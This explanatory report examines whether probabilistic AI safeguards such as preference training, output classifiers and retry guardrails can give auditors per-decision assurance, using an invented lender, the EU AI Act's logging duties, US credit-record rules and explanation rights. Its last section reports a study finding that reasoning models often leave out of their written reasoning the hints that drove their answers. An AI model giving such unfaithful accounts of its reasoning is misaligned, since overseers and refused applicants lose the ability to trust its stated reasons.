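# Can probabilistic AI safety methods give regulators auditable assurance for each decision?

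## What would it mean to assure a single AI decision?

Companies in finance, insurance and health care now use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to help make decisions about individual people, such as whether to cover an insurance claim, flag a payment as suspicious or approve a loan. Developers constrain these models mostly with probabilistic safety methods, which make bad outputs less likely but do not rule them out. The effectiveness of such a method describes its performance across many outputs, but an auditor or a refused customer usually wants evidence about one decision.

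Per-decision assurance is evidence about a single decision. The term covers several different things, and people who disagree about whether AI can provide it sometimes mean different ones.

### Three probabilistic safety methods

Preference training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), changes the model itself. People rate or compare the model's outputs, and developers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that it produces outputs people rate highly. *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) divides the process into supervised fine-tuning, preference modelling, and reinforcement learning. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) argue that such training improves how a model tends to behave, but that the model still needs checks while it runs, partly because later compression or retraining can weaken the training's effects.

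An output classifier is a second model that scores the first model's output and blocks it when the score passes a threshold, without changing the first model. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are two well-known examples. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that guardrails both miss violations and raise false alarms. A missed violation is a forbidden output that the classifier lets through, and a false alarm is a permitted output that it blocks. Whoever sets the threshold decides how many more of one error to accept in exchange for fewer of the other.

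A retry-based guardrail checks a model's output and, if it fails, has the model generate another, until one passes or the process reaches a limit. The check can be a classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a fixed rule, meaning code or logic that always gives the same verdict on the same input. Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, describe such a loop in HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*. A model drafts a compliance checklist, a logic engine tests each item, and invalid items go back to the model at most three times.

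*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that no deployment relies on only one of these checks, and that the usual sequence is a lightweight fixed filter for known patterns, then a classifier for meaning, then a validator for business rules and output format.

### Why the same question can get two answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

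$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. Raising the temperature spreads the probability more evenly across tokens, while lowering it concentrates the probability on the top-scoring token. The program then typically draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system has four possible next steps, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At temperature 1, the probabilities are 0.637 for looking up the order, 0.202 for escalating the case, 0.142 for asking for clarification and 0.019 for denying the request. The system would therefore deny roughly one in fifty identical requests. At temperature 0.5, the probability of a denial falls to 0.001. Each token also becomes part of the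 input for the next one, so one different draw can change the rest of the text and any action that follows from it.

Even at temperature zero, where the program always takes the highest-scoring token, output still varies on ordinary servers. Horace He tested this for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* by giving an open model the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, but at the 103rd, 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The variation arises because a server processes several customers' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different scores, which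 can change the highest-scoring token when two nearly tie. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect both in production and in offline use.

The model's surroundings also vary. Hydari and Iqbal point to live databases, retrieved documents, provider updates, and guardrails, since a retry changes the steps that follow. They also warn against equating "stochastic" with "unrepeatable", because someone who controls the model, software, hardware, inputs, and random-number seed gets the same text again.

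### An invented lender

In this invented example, a lender has a language model draft one million credit decisions a year. Each draft grants or refuses credit and gives reasons in a sentence or two. A rule forbids decisions based on a ground such as the applicant's religion, and a filter reads every draft and is meant to block any that break the rule. Before filtering, 2% of drafts break the rule. The filter catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 1% of the drafts that comply.

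These percentages describe the drafts as a group. They also depend on the assumption that someone with enough time could determine whether any given draft relies on religion. That assumption is generous, because a draft may never mention religion but still rely on the name of the applicant's school, which can indicate it.

Suppose an applicant asks for a car loan in March. The model drafts a refusal that cites unstable income, the filter passes it, and the lender sends the letter. An examiner opens the file in September.

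### Four demands on one refusal

The examiner might want any of the following:

- A record: a stored account of what went into the decision, what came out and which checks ran.
- A replay: running the decision again from the record and getting the same result.
- A statement of reasons: an accurate account of why this decision came out as it did.
- A guarantee: a demonstration that this decision complied with a stated rule.

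Suppose the lender has logged everything, using the Decision Trace, a format that Zhou and colleagues propose for safety checks. For each check, it records the stage responsible, the policy applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome, including approvals as well as interventions. The examiner can then establish that the filter ran on the March draft and let it through, but nobody at the lender can say why the model turned this applicant down. The log contains the words "unstable income" because the model generated them, and even a longer log would not show whether they describe what drove the refusal.

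Recording more detail can even make auditing harder. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports that a full trace of a single run of CartPole, a toy problem in which a program learns to balance a pole on a cart, has about 97,646 steps. Every step is accurate, but no human can inspect them all. The trace also contains nothing about situations the program never met.

The content of a lender's log matters more than its size. *Brain API* (2026) compared an ordinary log, which stores one proposal and one verdict, with a richer record, using six questions an auditor might ask. An auditor could answer two of them from the ordinary log: whether the system admitted the request, and why it rejected what it rejected. The richer record was enough to answer all six, including what else the system considered and whether a compliant alternative was available. Both the questions and the richer design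 came from the paper, so the comparison probably favors that design. The gap is still real, because a log that stores only one proposal cannot show what the alternatives were.

If the lender also saved the seed and the software version, it can replay the March request and reproduce the refusal word for word. This shows the examiner that the file records what produced the output. It doesn't show why the model refused the application, and replay would reproduce a refusal based on religion just as exactly.

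Conversely, *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes a bank that has a faithful explanation of a mortgage denial but lacks the historical system states needed to reconstruct it. The car-loan lender would be in that position if it knew which debt had led it to reject the application but had not kept the credit bureau's reply, and the bureau had since updated the file. The paper also finds that a bank can improve its explanations largely through its own choices about what data to keep, whereas replay depends on outsiders, including the AI provider. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) accordingly measures two things separately: whether a decision and the steps towards it repeat, and whether the information available during that run supports the statements in the output.

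A lender can guarantee that a decision followed a rule without explaining the decision. Suppose the lender strips the religion field from every application, and a fixed rule confirms that the March application reached the model without it. This proves, with no error rate, that the lender obeyed the rule "the model receives no religion field" for this applicant. It doesn't explain the refusal or show that the lender met the rule the examiner cares about, because the name of the school was still in the application. A guarantee covers only the rule that someone wrote down. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues for building enforcement into a system's structure, but accepts that a system that enforces a bad policy with certainty carries out the bad policy.

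A lender could also have a complete record, an exact replay and a truthful explanation of a decision that broke the rule, and these would be strong evidence against the lender.

Nobody can replay a decision without a record of it, or convince anyone six months later that it came with a guarantee. But a record alone does not make a decision replayable or guaranteed. Official language can blur this distinction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines auditability as the principle that an agent's decisions and actions stay "reconstructible and verifiable by authorised parties". A firm could read "reconstructible" as requiring good logs or exact replay. "Verifiable" might mean that nobody has tampered with the log, or that the agent kept to its rules.

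### The strong claim and the weak claim

Some writers claim that a probabilistic safeguard can never satisfy an auditor or, in a weaker form of the claim, that it cannot do so alone.

Sanjay Kumar's *Why Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence Cannot Be Audit Grade* comes closest to working out the strong claim. Kumar assumes that the preserved record must uniquely determine the outcome, but exempts systems that record every source of randomness, so the argument is narrower than the title suggests.

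Software vendors put it more bluntly. PolicyLayer's *What is Deterministic Enforcement?* calls guardrails built on language models "unsuitable for security enforcement". AgenticRail's *Deterministic AI Enforcement* rules out any probabilistic element in the layer that permits or blocks an agent's actions. MightyBot's *Why AI Agents Need Deterministic Policy Enforcement* tells regulated firms that they cannot satisfy examiners' requests without determinism. The AWS engineers argue that using a language model to judge another model's output cannot give the formal, auditable guarantee that regulated industries need, because both systems are probabilistic.

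Most of these people have something to sell. PolicyLayer, AgenticRail and MightyBot market rule-based enforcement, and AWS sells the logic engine that its engineers' design uses. Kumar founded DeterministicAI.tech, and a companion paper, *The Deterministic Computation Law* (2025), links to the company's site. His Stackforce profile, *Sanjay Kumar*, lists 11 pending US patents. Investors are also interested. Pramaana Labs, a startup that puts a proof-checker on top of a language model, raised $27 million in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pramaana Labs raised $27M to wrap AI in mathematical proof* (2026).

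Marketing claims need careful reading, though a commercial motive doesn't make them wrong. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) offers "mathematical guarantees rather than probabilistic testing" and "up to 99% accuracy" in the same sentence. An accuracy rate is a statistical measure, much like the ones the product is supposed to replace.

The vendors also use "probabilistic" both for a check that may give different verdicts on the same input, which is PolicyLayer's complaint, and for one that may be wrong in some share of cases. These defects are separate. If the lender runs its filter on a setup that holds the arithmetic constant, the filter will return the same score for the same draft every time but still catch only 95% of violations. A badly written fixed rule also gives repeatable results, including the same errors on every run.

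The weak claim has more careful defenders. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) calls model judges the only scalable option for evaluating meaning, but adds five layers of fixed checks, any of which can reject what the judge approves. The judge cannot reverse those rejections. The paper also lists three kinds of failure that it has no mechanical way to address. *SARC* (2026) accepts output filters for systems that only generate text, but objects to relying on them to enforce hard constraints in regulated deployment. McCann, whose company Mashin has a stake in the matter, grants that layers of filters can be safe enough for many uses, but wants structural enforcement underneath them where a single failure would be severe, as in financial transactions or medical decisions.

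If the strong claim is right, the lender could never satisfy the examiner about the March refusal by improving the filter's 95% or 1% figures. If the weak claim is right, the lender can keep the filter as long as something else supplies what the examiner asked for, perhaps a fuller record, a fixed rule, or a loan officer who reviews the case. Much therefore depends on which of the four things the examiner is entitled to ask for.

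## What must be recorded about each decision?

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. *Article 12* requires companies to build high-risk systems that can automatically record events throughout the system's lifetime. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so it would cover the invented lender's model if the lender did business in the EU.

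### The AI Act's logging duties

Article 12 gives three purposes for the logs. The first is to help identify situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have changed so much that its original assessment no longer covers it. The second is to help the provider, the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, monitor it after release. The third is to help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor how it runs. A lender that builds its own system is both provider and deployer.

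For most systems, the Act does not list what a log entry must contain. It requires logging of "events relevant for" the three purposes, at a level of traceability that suits the system's intended purpose. A lender could argue that monthly counts of blocked drafts, plus an alert when approvals drop sharply in one district, meet this requirement. An examiner could answer that even a single refusal based on religion endangers a fundamental right and cannot be found in a monthly count. The examiner has the better argument where a system decides about individuals, but the wording does not settle the matter. It also does not specify whether the lender must keep the filter's score or the drafts that the filter rejected.

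Only remote biometric identification gets a list. These systems recognise people at a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database, and their logs must show at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Even this list is less detailed than it looks. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization, defines operational use as a continuous period during which the system is active. Under that definition, a single use could cover every face that passes a camera in an afternoon. The minimum record includes entries about particular people only when the system finds a match. If the system fails to recognise someone in the database, the record shows only that it was running and which database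 it searched. The list also omits the similarity score and the threshold.

Articles 19 and 26(6) of the Act require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires. A lender outside those rules that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the log of a 10 March refusal before an examiner arrived in late September.

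The words "under its control" also matter because a lender that rents a model over the internet controls only some of the records. It can store every prompt and reply, but it does not control the model company's server logs, which may be the only record of exactly which software produced a reply.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the amendment postpones three sections of the Act together, so the retention duties take effect at the same time as Article 12.

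### What the draft standards add

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. A system that conforms to one is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement, though companies can comply with the Act in other ways. Standards committees are drafting two documents that would spell out what Article 12 requires. The CEN draft, prEN 18229-1, addresses the Act directly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a general standard on AI logging from the two main international standards bodies. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes the international text as supplying the technical specification and the European one as fitting it to the law.

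Neither text is final. The Serbian standards body ISS (2026) lists a 12-week ballot on the European draft, with voting open from 28 May 2026. Smith reports that the international text had reached its final-draft stage by early June. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for the Act, which covers quality management, and says the rest are still in development. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The planned publication date for prEN 18229-1 is 30 May 2027, which would leave lenders about six months to adapt.

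The text may change less than usual before then. CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart, CENELEC (2025), decided to let delayed AI standards skip the final vote after a positive first ballot and to leave the comments for the next version. If the logging standard takes that route, companies will first have to work with something close to the May 2026 draft. The process has drawn criticism, and the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a request in late November for more openness about how these standards are developed.

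In the European draft, a note to the definition of traceability explains that, under Article 12, the term means the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning. The reconstruction must be good enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

That is a test of the system, and a wrong decision can pass it. Suppose the lender's March log shows that the approved model, with the approved filter and threshold, received a request to assess a car loan. An examiner could verify everything the definition mentions even if the model had refused the loan because of the applicant's school. IRP Book's *Chapter 12* interprets the Act more strictly. It holds that a log must allow someone to reconstruct a decision, so an entry showing only that the system ran at 14:32 is not enough. The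 AI Act itself refers to traceability "of the functioning" of a system, which favours the narrower reading, though a court could still disagree with a standards committee.

How much traceability a system needs depends on its provider's own risk assessment. Under the CEN draft, the provider answers questions about each hazardous situation it has identified, and the answers trigger extra requirements. For example, if any associated harm is irreversible, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights. It can be economic, and the victim need not have noticed it, so a discriminatory refusal of credit counts. Whether that harm is irreversible is a matter of judgement, because the lender can later reverse the refusal but can't restore a job the applicant lost because they had no car.

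The draft then groups the events to log by purpose: analysing hazardous situations, detecting substantial modifications, monitoring after release, and helping deployers to monitor. Its examples of events include changes in sensor readings, prediction accuracy, security status and data quality. These examples suit a factory machine better than a loan desk, though a new loan application would count as a change in input. The definition of an event also includes an expected change that does not occur, which is useful to the lender's examiner. If the filter crashes and a draft goes out unchecked, the missing check is an event to log.

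The ISO/IEC draft comes closer to individual decisions, because it sorts events by what triggers an entry:

- Operation: software errors, unusual inputs, potential attacks, a user's request and the outcome of that request.
- Automated monitoring: detected bias, inputs outside the system's domain, and model drift, meaning a decline in performance as conditions change.
- Human oversight: interventions by the people in charge of the system.

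If a loan application counts as a user request and the letter as its outcome, a lender that used both triggers would log two entries for every applicant. But the draft also has companies choose the relevant events according to risk. It lists decisions among the things logs *can* include, and standards use "can" for possibilities and "shall" for requirements. Its introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running.

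*EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises what the draft requires log entries to contain. When something goes wrong, the log must record the error, its severity, the state of the system, the failed operation, any retry attempts, any fallback, and whether the system notified a user or escalated the problem. The log also includes timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities.

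### Sector rules that start from the transaction

Some older rules are stricter because they attach the record to a particular order, batch or application.

US stockbrokers have worked under record-keeping rules for decades. Rule 17a-3 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a memorandum of each customer order, with the account, the terms, the times of receipt and execution, the price, and the people responsible. Rule 17a-4 governs how long and in what form a firm keeps it. An electronic system must either prevent anyone from overwriting or erasing a record, or keep a time-stamped trail of every change. A firm must complete the same fields whether an AI agent or a human places the trade, and none of those fields records the reason for the trade. Rule 17a-4 also covers business communications that the firm sends, so it may not cover a draft that a filter blocks.

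In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates electronic records through 21 CFR Part 11. Other FDA rules determine which records a company must keep, such as the one requiring a drug manufacturer to document each significant step in making each batch. Part 11 requires companies to validate the computer systems holding such records and to keep a time-stamped audit trail of operators' entries and changes, without obscuring earlier information. If the software has already saved a model's first draft as part of a batch record, and the model then retries, the second draft must therefore not silently replace the first. Since 2003, however, the FDA has said that it will use discretion in enforcing several of these requirements, including those on validation and audit trails.

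Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, is the rule closest to the lender's case. A creditor must keep each application, any other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice of the decision and the statement of reasons for a refusal. When a model drafts the decision, the information used would naturally include the credit report and any documents that the software retrieved and put in the prompt. It arguably also includes rejected drafts, if the guardrail feeds them back to the model with a description of what was wrong.

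| Rule | What the record is about | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU's AI Act | Events in the running of a system | Six months |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Each order; each business communication | Three years, the first two in an easily accessible place; six years for ledgers |
| FDA rules on drug batches | Each batch | One year after the batch expires, for most drugs |
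| Regulation B | Each credit application | 25 months after notice of the decision; shorter for business credit |

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a creditor with a computerised system need not store a copy of a document, such as a refusal letter, if it can regenerate all the pertinent information in time for an examination. This works when a program fills in a fixed template from stored codes, but it may fail when a language model wrote the letter, because running the same model again may produce different reasons. A lender that has not made sure it can reproduce the letter exactly should store a copy.

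Some financial rules are less specific. An EU regulation on financial firms' computer security, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Logging* (2024), requires firms to set up logging procedures but leaves them to identify which events to log and how long to keep the logs. It aims to detect intrusions and misuse of data, so a log that complied might not show why a firm refused a customer a loan.

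### Filters, retries and training in the log

None of these recording duties rules out a probabilistic filter. For the March refusal, the lender can store the text of the draft, the version of the filter, the threshold, the score, the verdict and the time. A score of 0.31 against a threshold of 0.5 is as easy to record as a fixed rule's "pass". The duties require an accurate entry, and an entry can be accurate even when the verdict it records is wrong. MightyBot's claim that regulated firms cannot satisfy examiners without determinism is therefore wrong about record-keeping, though it may hold for examiners' other demands.

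Storage is not much of an obstacle either. If each of the lender's million yearly decisions produced 30 kilobytes of text, roughly 5,000 words, a year's log would take up 30 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. The ISO/IEC draft does warn that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down.

The system can log an error when the filter blocks a draft, but a violation that the filter misses gets the same kind of entry as a compliant draft. On the lender's figures, this happens with 1,000 drafts a year. An examiner who searches the log for errors will find the violations that the filter caught, mixed with its false alarms, but none of those that reached customers. To find the others, somebody has to reread decisions that the log marks as fine, which is possible only if the lender kept the full text of passed drafts as well as blocked ones.

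The choice of what to record matters more when the model retries. Suppose the model's first attempt had refused the March applicant with a reference to his mosque, the filter had blocked it, and the second attempt had cited unstable income. A log of only the final attempt would show a normal refusal that passed its check, while a log of both would give the examiner good grounds to suspect that the second reason was a cover for the first. The lender therefore has an obvious motive to keep the shorter log. This is why the retry attempts in the international draft matter. They appear there as part of error handling, so a company might avoid logging them by treating a blocked attempt as routine operation. That would be hard to defend, because the draft's definition of an error includes any discrepancy between an output and the specified condition.

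Preference training leaves no record of this kind, because it happened months before the March application and no separate step of it runs when the model drafts the letter. The lender can record which version of the model it used and keep the developer's documents about that version. This fits the European draft's definition of traceability, which concerns whether the system matched its approved version. Retraining can also be a separate event if it changes the system enough to count as a substantial modification. But if the developer updates the model without changing its name, the lender's log will show the same version before and after, and the examiner will see no sign of the change.

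### Long retention and data protection

The text of a loan file contains a lot of personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may collect only the personal data it needs for its purposes, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as those purposes require. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit. If an applicant asks the lender to erase a log, the lender has good grounds to refuse while the law requires it to keep that log. Once the required period ends, the lender needs another reason to keep it, such as a likely lawsuit.

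Free text makes this worse because a language model may receive the applicant's entire letter, including an illness or a divorce that has no bearing on the loan, whereas a conventional scoring program stores a few dozen fields chosen in advance. *Accounting*, part of the UK Ministry of Justice's security guidance, warns that logs can pick up sensitive data by accident when a system is "unexpectedly verbose". It sets a default upper limit of two years for keeping security logs, subject to other legal requirements. Regulation B in the US requires lenders to keep consumer credit files for at least 25 months. The two rules cover different records in different countries, but a multinational lender that kept everything in one log with one deletion date could easily break one rule while obeying the other.

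The CEN draft's rule on irreversible harm could extend retention much further. Discrimination often shows up only as a pattern across thousands of decisions, which may take years to notice. A provider that must keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm does not know in advance how long to keep them. Data protection authorities also tend to distrust the argument that data may be needed one day.

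Both drafts define de-identification, which breaks the link between a record and the person it concerns, and the ISO/IEC draft treats it as one possible step in logging. De-identified logs can still be used to monitor error rates or drift, but they are of little use to the examiner with the March file, who has to know which entry belongs to which applicant. A lender could partly solve this by keeping the names in a separate store, with tight access and its own deletion date, and linking them to the decision text through a code. The text remains personal data under the GDPR as long as the link exists, so splitting the log reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't end the duty to delete.

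Evidence about religion is the hardest to keep. The lender may need to know some applicants' religion to find out whether its filter misses refusals based on religion, and the GDPR protects such data especially strictly. US law is less strict. Regulation B lets a creditor keep this information in the file if the applicant volunteered it, but forbids using it in the decision. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) now also allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only exceptionally and where strictly necessary. Deployers must also meet the conditions that the Act already imposed on providers, including deleting the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. After that, an examiner can read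 the results of the lender's test but cannot repeat it on the same applicants.

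## When must a decision be explained, and can a language model explain it?

When a computer rejects a person's loan application, the person has a right to reasons in both the EU and the United States. The EU right comes mainly from data protection law and takes effect when the person asks. US law requires the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application and either give its reasons or explain that the applicant can request them.

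### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In the leading EU case, an Austrian phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit-rating firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. CK relied on the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The firm sent her a score and told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

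The information the firm sent did not even fit the refusal, because it showed that CK had very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided the firm had already done enough. CK sued again, and the new court asked an expert what a proper answer would contain. The expert wanted the firm to disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted it to list the scores that the same formula produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

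The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, how much of this the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a form that the person can understand. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of a company's system doesn't excuse it from this duty.

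The words "actually applied" mean that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the result that lost CK her contract. If that result differed from the one it had sent her, it also had to explain the difference.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the invented lender might tell its March applicant, "We would have approved this loan if you had held your job for two years instead of four months." *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release, goes slightly further than the judgment's wording. It says the company must explain how it used the person's data as well as which data it used, but the release is not binding.

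A company that claims a trade secret must hand the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) advises companies to prepare a simple explanation in advance so they can avoid disclosing their algorithms. A lender that rents a language model may have nothing to hand over, because the secrets belong to the model company.

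This arrangement gives applicants a right to a true explanation but few ways to check it. The Vienna court had worried that companies could send false information, and in practice it will mostly be authorities and judges who have to detect it.

The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU interpreted this broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Arthur Cox's summary, an automated credit score is itself a decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The rule would therefore probably still apply to a lender whose loan officer signs whatever the model drafts, but it might not if the officer really reconsiders each file.

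### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 partly fills that gap, because it also covers decisions that people make with the help of an AI system. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk because of its use, except systems for critical infrastructure. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

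The lender could easily explain the system's role by saying that a language model drafted the refusal, a filter checked it and nobody reviewed it. The main elements of the decision are harder to explain, because they presumably include the reason for the refusal.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant like CK would still rely on the GDPR. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and the general starting date for its chapter was 2 August 2026. But the right depends on a classification that does not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can use it before then.

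### The US adverse-action notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. Under Regulation B, these must be the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on it. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe the factors it "actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, just because it would puzzle the applicant. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. In this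 respect, US law requires less than the CJEU does.

Under the commentary, the reasons a lender gives must be factors that the system scored if it uses a scoring system, or factors "actually reviewed by the person making the decision" if it uses judgement. Regulation B treats every method other than a statistically sound scoring system as judgemental, which probably includes a language model that reads a file and writes a verdict. The commentary's wording fits such a model badly, because no person makes the decision and a model that receives the whole file has, in a sense, reviewed every word of it. The general rule still applies, so the March letter complies only if unstable income really was a principal reason for the refusal.

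### Which CFPB circulars still stand

The CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars. One, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that failing to understand their own model is no defence. An endnote adds that methods for explaining a model's decision after the fact only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for the least interpretable models.

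Circular 2023-03, which the Federal Register (2024) reprinted, gave examples of reasons that are too vague. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not comply if an algorithm refused people because of their profession. Nor would "purchasing history" if it cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, and the lender might have to name the type of shop. By this standard, "unstable income" may be too vague for the March letter if the actual reason was the applicant's recent change of job.

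Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The withdrawal is easy to miss because the agency's website still carried the full text of Circular 2022-03 in July 2026. The page for the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) now has only a notice that its content has been archived.

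Liput (2026) reports in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued a "Circular 2026-03" on 5 May 2026. This is probably a mistake for Circular 2022-03, since the description closely matches the old circular, including the word "uninterpretable". Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists only one active circular, about credit card rewards, but the law firm last updated it a month before the supposed date of issue. A new circular would also seem inconsistent with the policy the CFPB announced in the Federal Register (2025) of issuing guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies. However, the same notice described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", so a reissue is possible.

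The withdrawal does not change the lender's duty to give accurate reasons, which comes from ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* states that circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Federal enforcement has changed more, since the CFPB also announced that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require.

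Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. Goodwin's *CFPB Finalizes Rule To Scale Back ECOA Protections* (2026) lists disparate impact among the areas affected. Disparate impact is liability for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group, whatever the lender intended. Where applicants cannot bring such claims, a dispute about the March refusal would depend more on the lender's actual reason and less on how its refusals were distributed across religious groups. Two organisations challenged the changes in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

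### The Earnest settlement

US states can act when the CFPB does not. In July 2025 the student-loan company Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle a case about its AI underwriting models (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Massachusetts brought the case under its own consumer protection law (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*).

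The state alleged that Earnest's refusal notices did not give the real reasons, because of how the company had designed its system. National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI Based Fair Lending Violations* also lists a lack of written policies for staff who overrode the models. The state further alleged that Earnest put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using a variable that measured how often former students of an applicant's school defaulted on their loans. Earnest had to drop certain variables, test its lending for fairness every year and report to the attorney general.

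No court tested these allegations, which concerned underwriting models rather than a language model that writes its own letters. But the complaint about the notices would also apply to the invented lender if "unstable income" was not the real reason for the refusal. The lender therefore needs to know how far it can trust a model's explanation of its own decision.

### Does written reasoning show what drove the answer?

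If the March draft began with "refused" and then gave reasons, the reasons came too late to influence the decision, though they might still describe it accurately. Developers can instead have a model reason in writing before it answers, so that the answer depends partly on the reasoning. Even then, the written reasoning may leave out something that mattered.

Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested how often this happens in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a particular answer. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another hid the answer in the question's metadata, and a third presented the answer as obtained through unauthorised access to a system. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably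 the cause, and the researchers corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. They checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned using the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

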